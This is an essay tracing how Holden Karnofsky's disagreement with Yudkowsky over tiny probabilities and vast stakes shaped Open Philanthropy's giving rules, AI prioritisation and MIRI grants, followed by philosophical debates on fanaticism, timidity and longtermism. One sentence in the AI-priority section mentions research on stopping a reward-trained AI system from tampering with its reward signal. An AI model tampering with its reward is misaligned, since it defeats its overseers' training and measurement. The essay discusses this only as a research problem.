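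Yudkowsky answered that a disaster with a 90% chance of ending humanity's long-run prospects is ninety times worse than one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate such chances well enough to use it. They disagreed mainly about AI. Both expected climate change and bioterrorism to cause recoverable disasters far more often than permanent ones.

Karnofsky also complained that people read Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and concluded that existential risk was the top cause without asking who was already working on it. According to the summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, he called many arguments for this work "right for the wrong reasons". Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed that neglect was crucial. Yudkowsky said that at some level of spending on existential risk, the next donation should go to malaria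 nets instead. He reread Bostrom's paper and found no errors, but wished it had warned readers that charities focused on existential risk might not be the best way to reduce it.

Karnofsky's preliminary view was that these risks were neglected. Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he started funding work on them, and Karnofsky replied, "less than Good Ventures has".

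They also discussed what to do when two plausible views of the world imply very different stakes. One of Karnofsky's colleagues believed that GiveWell couldn't influence the far future and should relieve present suffering. In an expected value calculation, the view with the larger stakes determines the choice. Karnofsky said he gave the two views closer to equal weight, which Yudkowsky compared to Bostrom's moral parliament.

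Yudkowsky objected with the example of a lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing somebody else $1 million. Each ticket does $10 of harm on average, but a person who weighs each possibility only by its probability, ignoring how much is at stake, will keep buying them. Karnofsky replied that he treated well-founded probabilities differently from guesses. He would let a large number dominate if he understood where it came from, but not "just because the made-up number in it is bigger". Yudkowsky himself wasn't much troubled by the problem, because he thought the risk from AI was greater than 50%.

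### One decision, worked both ways

That June, Karnofsky set out his approach in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means multiplying best guesses in a single chain and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the influence of each according to its robustness, roughly the chance that its conclusion would stay the same given more information and better reasoning.

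In Karnofsky's example, Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus and Charity B does basic research to make space colonization more likely. He used letters for the costs and benefits, so the starting figures here are only illustrations.

A sequence thinker might estimate that Charity A saves a life for $1,000, or 0.001 lives per dollar. She halves this because the evidence may overstate the benefit, and halves it again because the organisation may be less competent than it looks. That leaves 0.00025 lives per dollar.

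Suppose Charity B spends $1 million a year, raises the chance of colonization by one in a trillion, and would thereby secure a future worth 10^23 lives:

(10^−12 × 10^23) ÷ 10^6 = 100,000 lives per dollar

She now makes Karnofsky's much harsher cuts. She takes off 95% because the calculation is speculative, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts favour Charity A, and 95% because charities like A have a better record:

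100,000 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 12.5 lives per dollar

Charity B still comes out ahead by a factor of 50,000. Her cuts were 2,000 times larger for B than for A, but that difference has little effect on a number with 23 zeros.

A cluster thinker starts from the same facts. The estimate for Charity A is good and fairly reliable, which counts strongly in its favour. The estimate for Charity B is better but could be wildly wrong, so it counts only a little. Charity A also seems to be the better organisation, experts prefer it, and similar charities have done well, so she chooses Charity A. If the future were worth 10^38 lives instead of 10^23, the sequence thinker's result for B would rise by a factor of 10^15, but the cluster thinker would still choose A.

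Karnofsky argued that one bad estimate can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Robin Hanson had given ten conditions for cryonics to be worthwhile, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. If the true probability of one of them is 1 in 100,000, the result is useless. Karnofsky also pointed to forecasting systems that combine many models. If one model disagrees with the rest by a factor of 10^10, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the code. He gave the further example of a drunk person who thinks of a brilliant argument for jumping from a height, and who should be suspicious of it however large the promised benefit.

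Limiting the weight of expected value can lead funders to dismiss a large estimate that is correct. Karnofsky admitted that he had initially resisted several ideas he now thought extremely important, including effective altruists' views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks. He had seen them as naive chains of logic, but later found that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had realised. He thought the world needed more sequence thinking, which is good at producing unusual ideas, but he preferred cluster thinking for making final decisions.

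The method also doesn't specify what counts as a separate perspective. Expert opinion and the record of similar charities may both reflect the same experience. Merging them, or splitting the case for space research into three arguments, could change the balance. Karnofsky acknowledged that cluster thinking was hard to describe explicitly and could sound like a way of ending a conversation.

The essay grew out of the earlier dispute. Karnofsky presented it as a less formal defence of a position he had already argued for mathematically, and he acknowledged that it overlapped heavily with ideas from Muehlhauser, Beckstead and Jonah Sinick, who had all taken part in that dispute.

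### A formula for distrust

The essay had a technical companion, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky, 2014). Amodei and Beckstead discussed drafts of it with him. Suppose that several independent models each estimate the value of an action, that model i gives the value e_i, and that u_i is the standard deviation of the value the model would give if someone improved it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the combined estimate is

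Σ(e_i ÷ u_i²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ u_i²)

This extends the weighted average from the 2011 Bayesian adjustment to any number of models, and very rough estimates again count for little.

Karnofsky described how someone might go wrong without this step. They hear that a donation will save 10^50 lives and don't know how likely that is. To avoid seeming overconfident, they refuse to set the probability below one in a million, which gives the donation an expected value of 10^44 lives. They began by admitting ignorance but end up certain that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. Karnofsky thought they should instead spread their belief over everything from almost no lives to 10^49. An estimate that vague would leave their expectations for this donation close to what they would expect from any other.

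He still did not object to tiny probabilities as such. He said he would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, because that saves ten lives on average. He would refuse the same offer from a stranger on the street. His position is therefore close to fanaticism whenever he trusts the odds.

The model has a serious gap, which Karnofsky partly acknowledged in a note added that July. It uses medians because the long-tailed distributions he used had unrealistically high means, but expected value is a mean. If an action has a 99.9% chance of being worth one life and a 0.1% chance of being worth 10^40, its median value is one life but its expected value is 10^37. Karnofsky believed his points also held for means but hadn't built a satisfactory example. His formula therefore works best for people who already have some reason not to base their decisions on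 the extreme cases.

MIRI reviewed the piece and asked him to add that it considered itself to be working on a high-probability risk.

### Backing projects that will probably fail

GiveWell's research for large donors became the Open Philanthropy Project later in 2014, with Karnofsky in charge. In *Hits-based Giving* (April 2016), Open Philanthropy said it would support work more than 90% likely to fail. It judged a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths to be as good as one certain to prevent 500.

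It expected risky giving to do more good than safer giving in many cases, because a few great successes might account for most of what philanthropy achieves. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for farming research that led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. According to the essay, these examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since failed projects are easier to forget.

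Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement, though GiveWell's readers might have expected it to. It was also willing to look overconfident and poorly informed. In 2012, Karnofsky had counted a lack of impressive endorsements against the Singularity Institute. Even without those requirements, he wanted Open Philanthropy's staff to understand a field deeply, to consider the worst plausible result as well as the best, and to ask whether a problem was important, neglected and tractable (meaning that useful work on it was possible).

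The essay draws its argument from the history of philanthropy and venture capital, and notes an overlap with an essay by the investor Paul Graham. Its tolerance for a 10% chance of success resembles Yudkowsky's demand for a "medium probability", but the resemblance doesn't show that he influenced it.

### Dividing money between worldviews

Hits-based giving still compares grants by expected value, so a grant with one enormous estimate could in principle receive the whole budget. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (December 2016) gave reasons to avoid this. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs about facts, morals and methods that favours a certain kind of giving. Open Philanthropy would put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

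Karnofsky used chickens to illustrate the problem. GiveWell estimated that malaria nets could prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Campaigns aimed at companies could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25% better, that is equivalent to gaining a year of hen life for one cent. Anyone who values a hen's year as much as a human's should find the campaigns 10,000 times better than nets. If a hen's year counts for a hundredth as much, they are still 100 times better, and if hens don't matter, the campaigns do no good. These results differ because of the value placed on a hen's life, so more research on campaigns or nets can't remove the difference.

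Part of his answer was that large donors run out of good opportunities. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk or farm animal welfare, spending ten times as much might achieve only twice as much. Suppose a donor has ten equal sums to divide among ten worldviews. One sum achieves 5X units of good under the best worldview and X under each of the other nine. Putting all ten sums into the best worldview achieves 2 × 5X = 10X, while giving one sum to each achieves 5X + 9X = 14X.

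On these assumptions, spreading the money is better only if the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others. If it is 1,000 times as good, concentrating the money achieves 2,000X and spreading it achieves 1,009X. Karnofsky acknowledged that diminishing returns probably can't outweigh a difference of several orders of magnitude. Diminishing returns therefore don't justify spreading the money if one accepts Bostrom's numbers or strong longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters most of all.

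To keep the worldviews close together, he also relied on a particular kind of uncertainty. He wrote that some people would focus on the far future even if their arguments were more than 99% likely to be misguided, because the stakes were so high if they were right. He described his own uncertainty as different, "probably something along the lines of cluster thinking", and tended to see the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable in expected value. The essay also cites "Astronomical Waste" as part of one possible worldview. These references are clear evidence that the rule grew out of the earlier dispute, although the essay's reasoning may not persuade a reader who rejected the cap in 2014.

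His other argument required no common measure of value. People with different values might agree, before they know who will become rich, that whoever does will give some money to each of the others' favourite causes. Under the same diminishing returns, the rich person's own cause would lose nine-tenths of the money but only half of what that money would have achieved.

Karnofsky didn't recommend diversifying to someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year. A small donor convinced by "Astronomical Waste" could follow his advice and still give everything to reducing existential risk.

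### How AI became a priority

Open Philanthropy had already decided to make AI a major priority for 2016, and devoted more senior staff time to it than to any other cause. In May, Karnofsky explained the forecast behind this in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years, by 2036. He was moderately confident that a thorough investigation would agree, and highly confident that the chance was at least 1%.

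Karnofsky looked at a survey in which researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He took the survey evidence from a review by Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI and now worked with him. But Karnofsky thought such answers were mostly off the cuff, and he relied more on long technical discussions with three friends who worked on AI: Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He acknowledged the danger of relying on three junior researchers who weren't a representative sample.

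The 10% was a forecast of transformative AI, not of disaster. Karnofsky made the case for acting in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he also said he expected AI's effects to be mostly good. He worried about misuse by people seeking power and about accidents in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. He didn't think a globally catastrophic accident was very likely overall, but thought it might be likely enough to matter a great deal.

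He judged the cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. For importance, he compared AI with the greatest changes in history, not with 10^38 lost lives. He thought the stakes exceeded those of the American policy issues his team had studied by more than enough to offset a 10% chance of being relevant in time.

This argument doesn't give the probability that transformative AI would kill everyone, which is needed to calculate expected deaths. If that probability were 10%, then a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving would mean a 1% risk of extinction, or about 74 million expected deaths among the people alive in 2016. That would make the problem important without counting anyone unborn, but it wouldn't show that a grant could reduce the risk.

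Karnofsky's biggest doubt had long been about tractability, because he expected later technology to make early work irrelevant. This objection weakened once he believed that transformative AI might be only 20 years away and researchers had convinced him in conversation that there were already problems to work on. One was how to stop a system trained with rewards from tampering with its reward signal.

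He also checked whether the field was neglected, which he had said in 2014 he needed to do. He found few organisations working on the risks and only one very large private funder, Elon Musk. His team asked 35 AI researchers, including likely critics, for their views and spoke to 25 of them. The team met fewer strong sceptics than expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

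AI became a priority because Karnofsky changed his mind about the timing, the available work and the people involved, not because he accepted the calculation he had rejected in 2012. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published by Open Philanthropy in September 2016, he recalled that AI risk had once seemed to him a "strange preoccupation" of effective altruists. He now saw it as an important issue that they had noticed early. He had also guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, but he dropped that idea as he got to know them.

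His new case still depended on judgments that outsiders couldn't easily check. The 10% came largely from private conversations, and he listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

### The grants to MIRI

After choosing AI as a cause, Open Philanthropy still had to decide whether MIRI deserved funding. Beckstead led its investigation of MIRI in 2016. MIRI submitted five papers and results from its main research programme, on the mathematics of ideal reasoning. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and eight outside academics reviewed the papers, and Beckstead's colleague Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on the research programme.

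The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

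Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, a sixth of the two-year grant it had considered. It thought its assessment might be wrong, credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right goals before most others did, and wanted a variety of approaches in the field. Some of the money was a reward for taking part in the review.

| Year | General support | Main influence on the amount |
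|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Strong reservations about the research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | A very positive review by an outstanding outside researcher |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | A committee's combined judgments |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | The same committee's judgments |

These Open Philanthropy grants to MIRI total about $14.6 million. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but thought there was now a much more robust case that it had a "nontrivial chance" of great value. MIRI (2020) called the last of these grants its largest to date. Together with what remained of the 2019 grant, it covered about 60% of MIRI's predicted budget for two years.

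The grant amounts suggest that Open Philanthropy was not acting on the "if there's even a chance" argument, which Karnofsky had rejected in 2012, though the grants can look that way. Open Philanthropy cut the first grant sharply because of its doubts, and increased its support after an independent expert praised the work. A cluster thinker would probably have acted similarly, though the grant pages don't mention cluster thinking when they explain the decisions.

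### Showing confidence and scoring problems

In 2012 Muehlhauser admitted that the Singularity Institute's arguments were often vague. In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), he told Open Philanthropy's analysts how to avoid that fault. They should begin with a summary of their main conclusions, show which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and say how confident they are in each major claim and why. He complained that scientists often say little in their papers about how confident they are, and that some cite an entire book for a specific claim without giving a page number.

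A reader of such a report can see whether its conclusion depends on a careful estimate or a guess, which is what Karnofsky had wanted from arguments about vast stakes. But the guide's stated purpose is to help readers judge any analysis. It is connected to the earlier dispute through the man who wrote it, though he does not say in it that the dispute influenced him.

In *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, however, Open Philanthropy gave up the goal of explaining every decision fully enough for outsiders to criticise it. It thought this goal was right for GiveWell, whose recommendations are meant for the public, but not for itself.

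The charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, turned the comparison of causes into a scoring system. It rated each problem for scale, solvability and neglectedness, which are Open Philanthropy's three criteria under slightly different names. The definitions fit together so that the middle terms cancel:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

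The scores were logarithmic, so adding them did the work of multiplying the factors.

This framework makes people ask the question that Karnofsky found missing from "Astronomical Waste". Another $1 million increases a problem's resources by 0.1% if the problem already receives $1 billion a year, but by 10% if it receives $10 million. The framework doesn't limit large numbers, though, because it is still an expected value calculation, split into three parts. A scale score that counted 10^38 future lives would outweigh the other two parts unless somebody capped it.

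The reading list for 80,000 Hours' 2018 interview with Karnofsky includes both his criticism of the Singularity Institute and *Hits-based Giving*. The charity's staff plainly knew about the dispute, but the list doesn't show that they designed their scores in response to it. 80,000 Hours also isn't an independent check on Open Philanthropy's priorities, because the notes for one of its later interviews name Open Philanthropy as its largest financial supporter. The notes also disclose that Karnofsky's wife is president of Anthropic, Amodei's company. *Hits-based Giving* had accepted such close ties as a risk of relying on the people who know a field best.

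### The rules in 2025–2026

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, and the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It still practises hits-based giving and worldview diversification. 80,000 Hours still cites scale and neglectedness as reasons for ranking AI first among the world's problems.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It describes the second as preventing unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or "permanently curtail humanity's potential", which is very close to Bostrom's 2002 definition.

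The main argument for dividing money among worldviews has changed since 2016. Karnofsky treated the worldviews as roughly comparable in expected value then, but admitted that there might be no meaningful way to compare some of them. Coefficient Giving now argues mainly that worldviews often have no shared scale of value, and it generally divides its money according to how credible each one seems. Diminishing returns have become a supporting argument.

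This limits the influence of enormous numbers more firmly, because nobody can weigh 10^38 lives against other benefits without a common unit. Coefficient Giving accepts that it will therefore fail to do the most good by any single standard, and concedes that its position is philosophically controversial. It also says it might choose differently if one worldview came to dominate overwhelmingly, but it doesn't explain how anyone could establish that without the shared scale it rejects.

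## What philosophers showed about tiny probabilities and vast values

Open Philanthropy limited the influence of enormous numbers because calculations without a limit seemed to lead to bad decisions. That left open whether any consistent way of ranking gambles supports such a limit. Nick Beckstead had worked on this question in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He argued that what matters most, in expectation, is how our descendants develop over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He then spent two chapters on a paradox that threatened his argument.

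### Ten billion expected years

Beckstead gave humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for another billion years. If it did, he gave it at least a 1% chance of going on to last 100 trillion years by settling other stars. The expected length of the future is then at least

0.01 × 0.01 × 10^14 = 10^10 years

On this estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10,000 expected years of civilisation. Making the present century go twice as well would be worth one extra century, so the cut in risk is worth 100 times as much. Beckstead found it easy to believe that humanity could manage such a cut, since it had already tracked most large asteroids and reduced its nuclear arsenals.

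The sum treats the value of each period of history as independent of what happens in the others. Beckstead defended this with a story in which world leaders approve an asteroid defence system for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that an enormous, happy civilisation in an unreachable region of space planted life on Earth. It would be odd to lose interest in the asteroid system because the universe has already contained so much good, but somebody who thinks extra lives add less and less value may have to.

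Beckstead did not share Bostrom's conclusion that people should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophes. He thought a lasting change in values or social norms might make the whole future a thousandth better and might be much easier to achieve than preventing a catastrophe. Ordinary progress could matter too. Suppose there is a 1% chance of war between nuclear powers this century, a 1% chance that it becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that such a war kills everyone. If getting through the century a year faster lowers the chance of war by 1%, it lowers the risk of extinction by 10^−8, which is worth 100 expected years. Beckstead was open to another rough calculation showing a loss of 100 years instead, and thought only that the effects were unlikely to cancel out.

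Beckstead acknowledged that any given project will almost certainly do very little to change humanity's prospects. His case therefore depends on multiplying small chances by a huge value, and he found that multiplying this way conflicts with other principles that seem just as obvious. He had no solution, and recommended that people keep using their inconsistent principles but "use them tastefully".

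### The devil's offers

Beckstead later developed the paradox with the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). They imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. If you accept, he offers another exchange, again for ten times as many years and a 0.1% lower chance of success.

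| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies your expected years by 9.99, but after 50,000 trades you will almost certainly die that night. Yudkowsky's Lifespan Dilemma of 2009 has the same structure. Beckstead and Thomas proved that the difficulty is general, and that every theory of how good gambles are must have at least one of three properties:

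- **Recklessness:** for any certain good, a sufficiently large good is better at any probability above zero. This is nearly the same as fanaticism in Wilkinson's sense.
- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in the chance of winning it.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof builds a chain of trades. Unless you are timid, a large enough prize always makes the next small drop in probability worthwhile. Enough of these trades bring the probability as close to zero as you like. If betterness is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certainty you started with, so you are reckless.

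Beckstead and Thomas left the case for giving up transitivity to others and examined what the remaining choices cost.

### What timid people have to accept

Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of drawing a golden ticket, which sets off a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to upgrade the mechanism so that it saves 10,000, though the new version fails 1% of the time and then saves 999. A further upgrade saves 100,000 people, or 998 if it fails. Each upgrade looks like an obvious improvement. After 1,000 upgrades, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people, but the mechanism saves nobody if it fails. In some case like this one, somebody who is timid about saving lives has to prefer the original raffle to the final one, even though nobody would want to refuse any of the upgrades.

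A ceiling on value, the simplest form of timidity, also leads to strange choices about ordinary coin tosses. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring you very close to the ceiling, and you can choose between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra happy years are worth almost nothing to you, so you choose the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery.

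Timidity doesn't even rule out long shots. In another example from the paper, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't exclude a conspiracy theory that earlier generations suffered terribly and hid it. They can either benefit everyone alive slightly, or benefit a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already near the ceiling, so the benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. If the past was terrible, the world is far below the ceiling, and helping a few people can add more. A ceiling can therefore favour the second option even though the conspiracy theory is almost certainly false.

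### What reckless people have to accept

A reckless person will value some gambles more than any prize they could win from them. The best-known example is the St Petersburg game, which offers a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Every prize is finite, though, so you know before you play that you will be disappointed with whatever you win and would gladly swap it for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas showed that anyone reckless can build a similar gamble, even without accepting expected value theory, unless they deny the even more obvious principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

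Recklessness also leads back to Pascal's wager, because if a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than a century of life for certain, the same chance of living forever must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. These descendants can build a finite utopia or spend their resources looking for a way to create infinite value. A reckless civilisation would probably keep looking, even as it became more and more certain that it would find nothing.

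Anyone unsure which view is right faces a harder form of Wei Dai's 2011 question about moral uncertainty. Suppose you give a 99% probability to a theory that puts a ceiling on value and 1% to one that doesn't. If you handle moral uncertainty by expected utility, and follow the theories whenever they agree, your own scale of value has to be a weighted sum of theirs. Adding a bounded quantity to even a small multiple of an unbounded one gives an unbounded total, so your decisions will be reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that you can avoid this by following only the theory you find most credible, but then a view with a 49% chance of being right may have no effect on your decisions.

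### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that philosophers should accept fanaticism. The usual objection is that fanaticism seems absurd, and Wilkinson replies that human intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

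He also argued that people who reject fanaticism face a dilemma. Suppose you would never give up one certain rescue for a one-in-a-billion chance of anything, however good. If you would give up some smaller certain benefit for such a chance, then multiplying all the prizes by the same factor can reverse your choice, even though the structure of the gamble hasn't changed. If you wouldn't give up even the most trivial certain benefit, then there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as you like, such that no good at the lower probability, however vast, is better than the most trivial good at the higher probability.

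The argument Wilkinson found most persuasive concerns ancient India. On the total view, the value of an outcome includes every life ever lived, and nobody knows exactly how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. Nothing anyone does now can change how good it was, but the uncertainty can affect the comparison between a small certain benefit and a long shot at an enormous one. The small benefit raises the chance of reaching a given total only if the past falls just short of it, whereas the enormous one could make up for a past that fell far short. If the uncertainty is wide enough, with a substantial chance of extreme values, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching every possible total. It must then be the better choice, even for someone who rejects fanaticism.

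Suppose this person then spends years studying archaeology and learns the exact value of those past lives. The uncertainty that made the long shot preferable is gone, so the safe option is again at least as good. This would happen whatever that value turned out to be. Wilkinson thought it irrational, and more absurd than fanaticism, to prefer the long shot while knowing that any possible discovery would remove the preference.

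In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) replied that the principles behind such arguments also count against fanaticism. One principle is that lives in a distant galaxy, which you can't affect, should never change which option is better here. To test it, let W be the number of happy lives a St Petersburg game creates: 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. A separate coin toss decides the results of two more lotteries, X and Y.

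| Separate coin | Lives from X | Lives from Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2W − 1 | 2W |
| Tails | 2W − 1 | 1 | 2W |

Game W has a 1/2 chance of creating 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of creating 4, a 1/8 chance of creating 8, and so on. Game X has the same probabilities but creates one life fewer in each case, so W is better than X. W is better than Y for the same reason. If distant lives never matter, playing W both here and in another galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there. But however the coins land, both pairs create the same total number of lives, twice what W creates alone, so neither pair can be better.

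Russell found a similar conflict in the argument about the Indus Valley. Wilkinson assumed that if no possible discovery would make an option better, it isn't better now. Russell compared two separate St Petersburg games, one of which pays slightly more. The higher-paying game is better beforehand. But whatever prize it turns out to pay will be finite, so once you learn the result, you would rather play the other game. Wilkinson's assumption therefore implies that the higher-paying game wasn't better beforehand. This makes the assumption inconsistent with fanaticism, which Wilkinson had used it to prove.

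Fanaticism might still be true. Russell showed that weaker versions of the principles, with some further assumptions, support it again, but said he didn't know whether it was correct. He concluded, "All of the consistent views that emerge are very strange." People deciding where to donate therefore can't refute a conclusion just by calling it fanatical, but they aren't making an obvious mistake if they reject it.

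In *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) continued the argument in the same journal that published Wilkinson's paper. They defend people who are more cautious when more is at stake, such as those who will bet a pound but not a house. This caution is common, but Wilkinson treats it as inconsistent in his dilemma about scale.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. His main argument, as Wilkinson reports it, is that you only live once. Maximizing expected value works well for someone who takes the same bet millions of times, because the rare wins eventually outweigh the losses, but nobody lives long enough to take a one-in-a-quadrillion bet often enough to expect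 a win. Wilkinson thought this a fair point about a person's own life but a weaker one in ethics, because a great many people's decisions together determine how the world goes, and some of their unlikely bets will succeed.

A rule for ignoring small probabilities that would exclude every possible sequence of 100 coin flips can also exclude a serious danger, if someone divides the danger into enough unlikely parts. Suppose a city ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million, and it faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of a deadly flood. An engineer lists 10,000 equally likely ways the flood could happen, depending on which section of the barrier fails and when. Each has a probability of one in ten million, so the city ignores them all. If the engineer had listed the flood as a single outcome, its probability would have been above the threshold, and the city would have built a better barrier.

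Beckstead and Thomas repaired the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes. Under this version, which they call tail discounting, the 10,000 floods count together because they are all about equally bad. The mugger's prize is still ignored, because the total chance of anything that good is below the threshold.

The repaired rule still needs a sharp probability threshold. A gamble that creates 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than one that creates a single life with a probability just above it. Moving the threshold doesn't help much. If it is 0.00001, the rule rejects every gamble at that probability, but at 0.000011 a large enough prize still justifies any sacrifice.

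Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues that such a rule wouldn't stop people from working to prevent extinction. On most estimates, the chance that humanity dies out this century is well above any plausible threshold. One donor's chance of preventing it may fall below the threshold, but so may one engineer's chance of preventing the flood by inspecting a single bolt. If the rule applies to each person's contribution separately, it can require everybody to stop doing something that would very probably succeed if they all did it.

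### Strong longtermism

The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made the most influential academic case for putting the future first in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argued that effects on the far future matter most in determining which of our options are best, and distinguished this claim about value from a claim about what we ought to do. Their argument for both claims starts with estimates of how many people will live in the future, which they kept well below Bostrom's largest totals.

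One of their examples is advanced AI. They assumed that it has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, far lower than many researchers' estimates, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On these assumptions, the spending would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000.

| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 10^24 (main estimate) | 1 trillion |
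| 10^18 (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10^14 (restricted estimate) | 100 |

Malaria nets save about 0.025 lives per $100, so even the restricted estimate makes work on AI risk 4,000 times as effective per dollar. The number of future people could be ten billion times smaller than the main estimate without changing the ranking. There is far less evidence for the other inputs. Nobody has measured how much $1 billion changes the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the whole programme has only a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing one on these deliberately cautious figures, well below the 0.1% chance that Yudkowsky was usually happy to ignore.

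Greaves and MacAskill considered objections to fanaticism among the strongest against their view, according to a forum summary of Wilkinson's paper, and they cited his defence of fanaticism in reply. How much they need that defence depends partly on how long an action's effects last, which Christian Tarsney studied in "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism". He allowed for the chance that, in any given year, a later event cancels what a donor achieved today, such as a different catastrophe that destroys humanity. He found that work on the far future still does very well by expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world, most of this value comes from tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

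Suppose you are 99.9% sure that a project's benefits will fade within about 100 years, and think there is a 0.1% chance that they will last a billion years. The likely case adds about 100 years to the expected duration of the benefits, and the unlikely case adds a million. Almost all of the project's expected value then comes from an outcome you consider very unlikely. Tarsney concluded that longtermists must either defend optimistic claims about how long their influence will last or be willing to act on very small probabilities.

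### If the danger never passes

David Thorstad accepted expected value for the sake of argument and questioned the sums instead. In "High Risk, Low Reward", a 2023 paper, he pointed out that saving humanity this century doesn't save it from the next one. If each century carries a risk r of extinction, the number of centuries humanity can expect to survive, starting with this one, is

(1 − r) ÷ r

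If the risk r is 20% per century, close to what many people worried about existential risk estimate for this century, humanity can expect to survive four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk and leaving later risks alone would make humanity certain to survive this century, with four more still expected, for a total of five. The gain is one century whatever the value of r, because a lower risk makes the expected future longer but leaves less risk to remove.

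Beckstead's one-in-a-million reduction shrinks dramatically under these assumptions. It gives humanity an extra one-in-a-million chance of those five centuries:

10^−6 × 5 = 0.000005 centuries

That is about four and a half hours, compared with the 10,000 years he had calculated. The same correction reduces the value of Greaves and MacAskill's AI programme. With ten billion lives in each century, a one-in-100,000 cut in risk saves 500,000 lives for $1 billion, or 0.05 lives per $100. That is still twice as many as malaria nets save for the same money, but a donor who lowered either of the two guesses about AI by more than half would prefer the nets.

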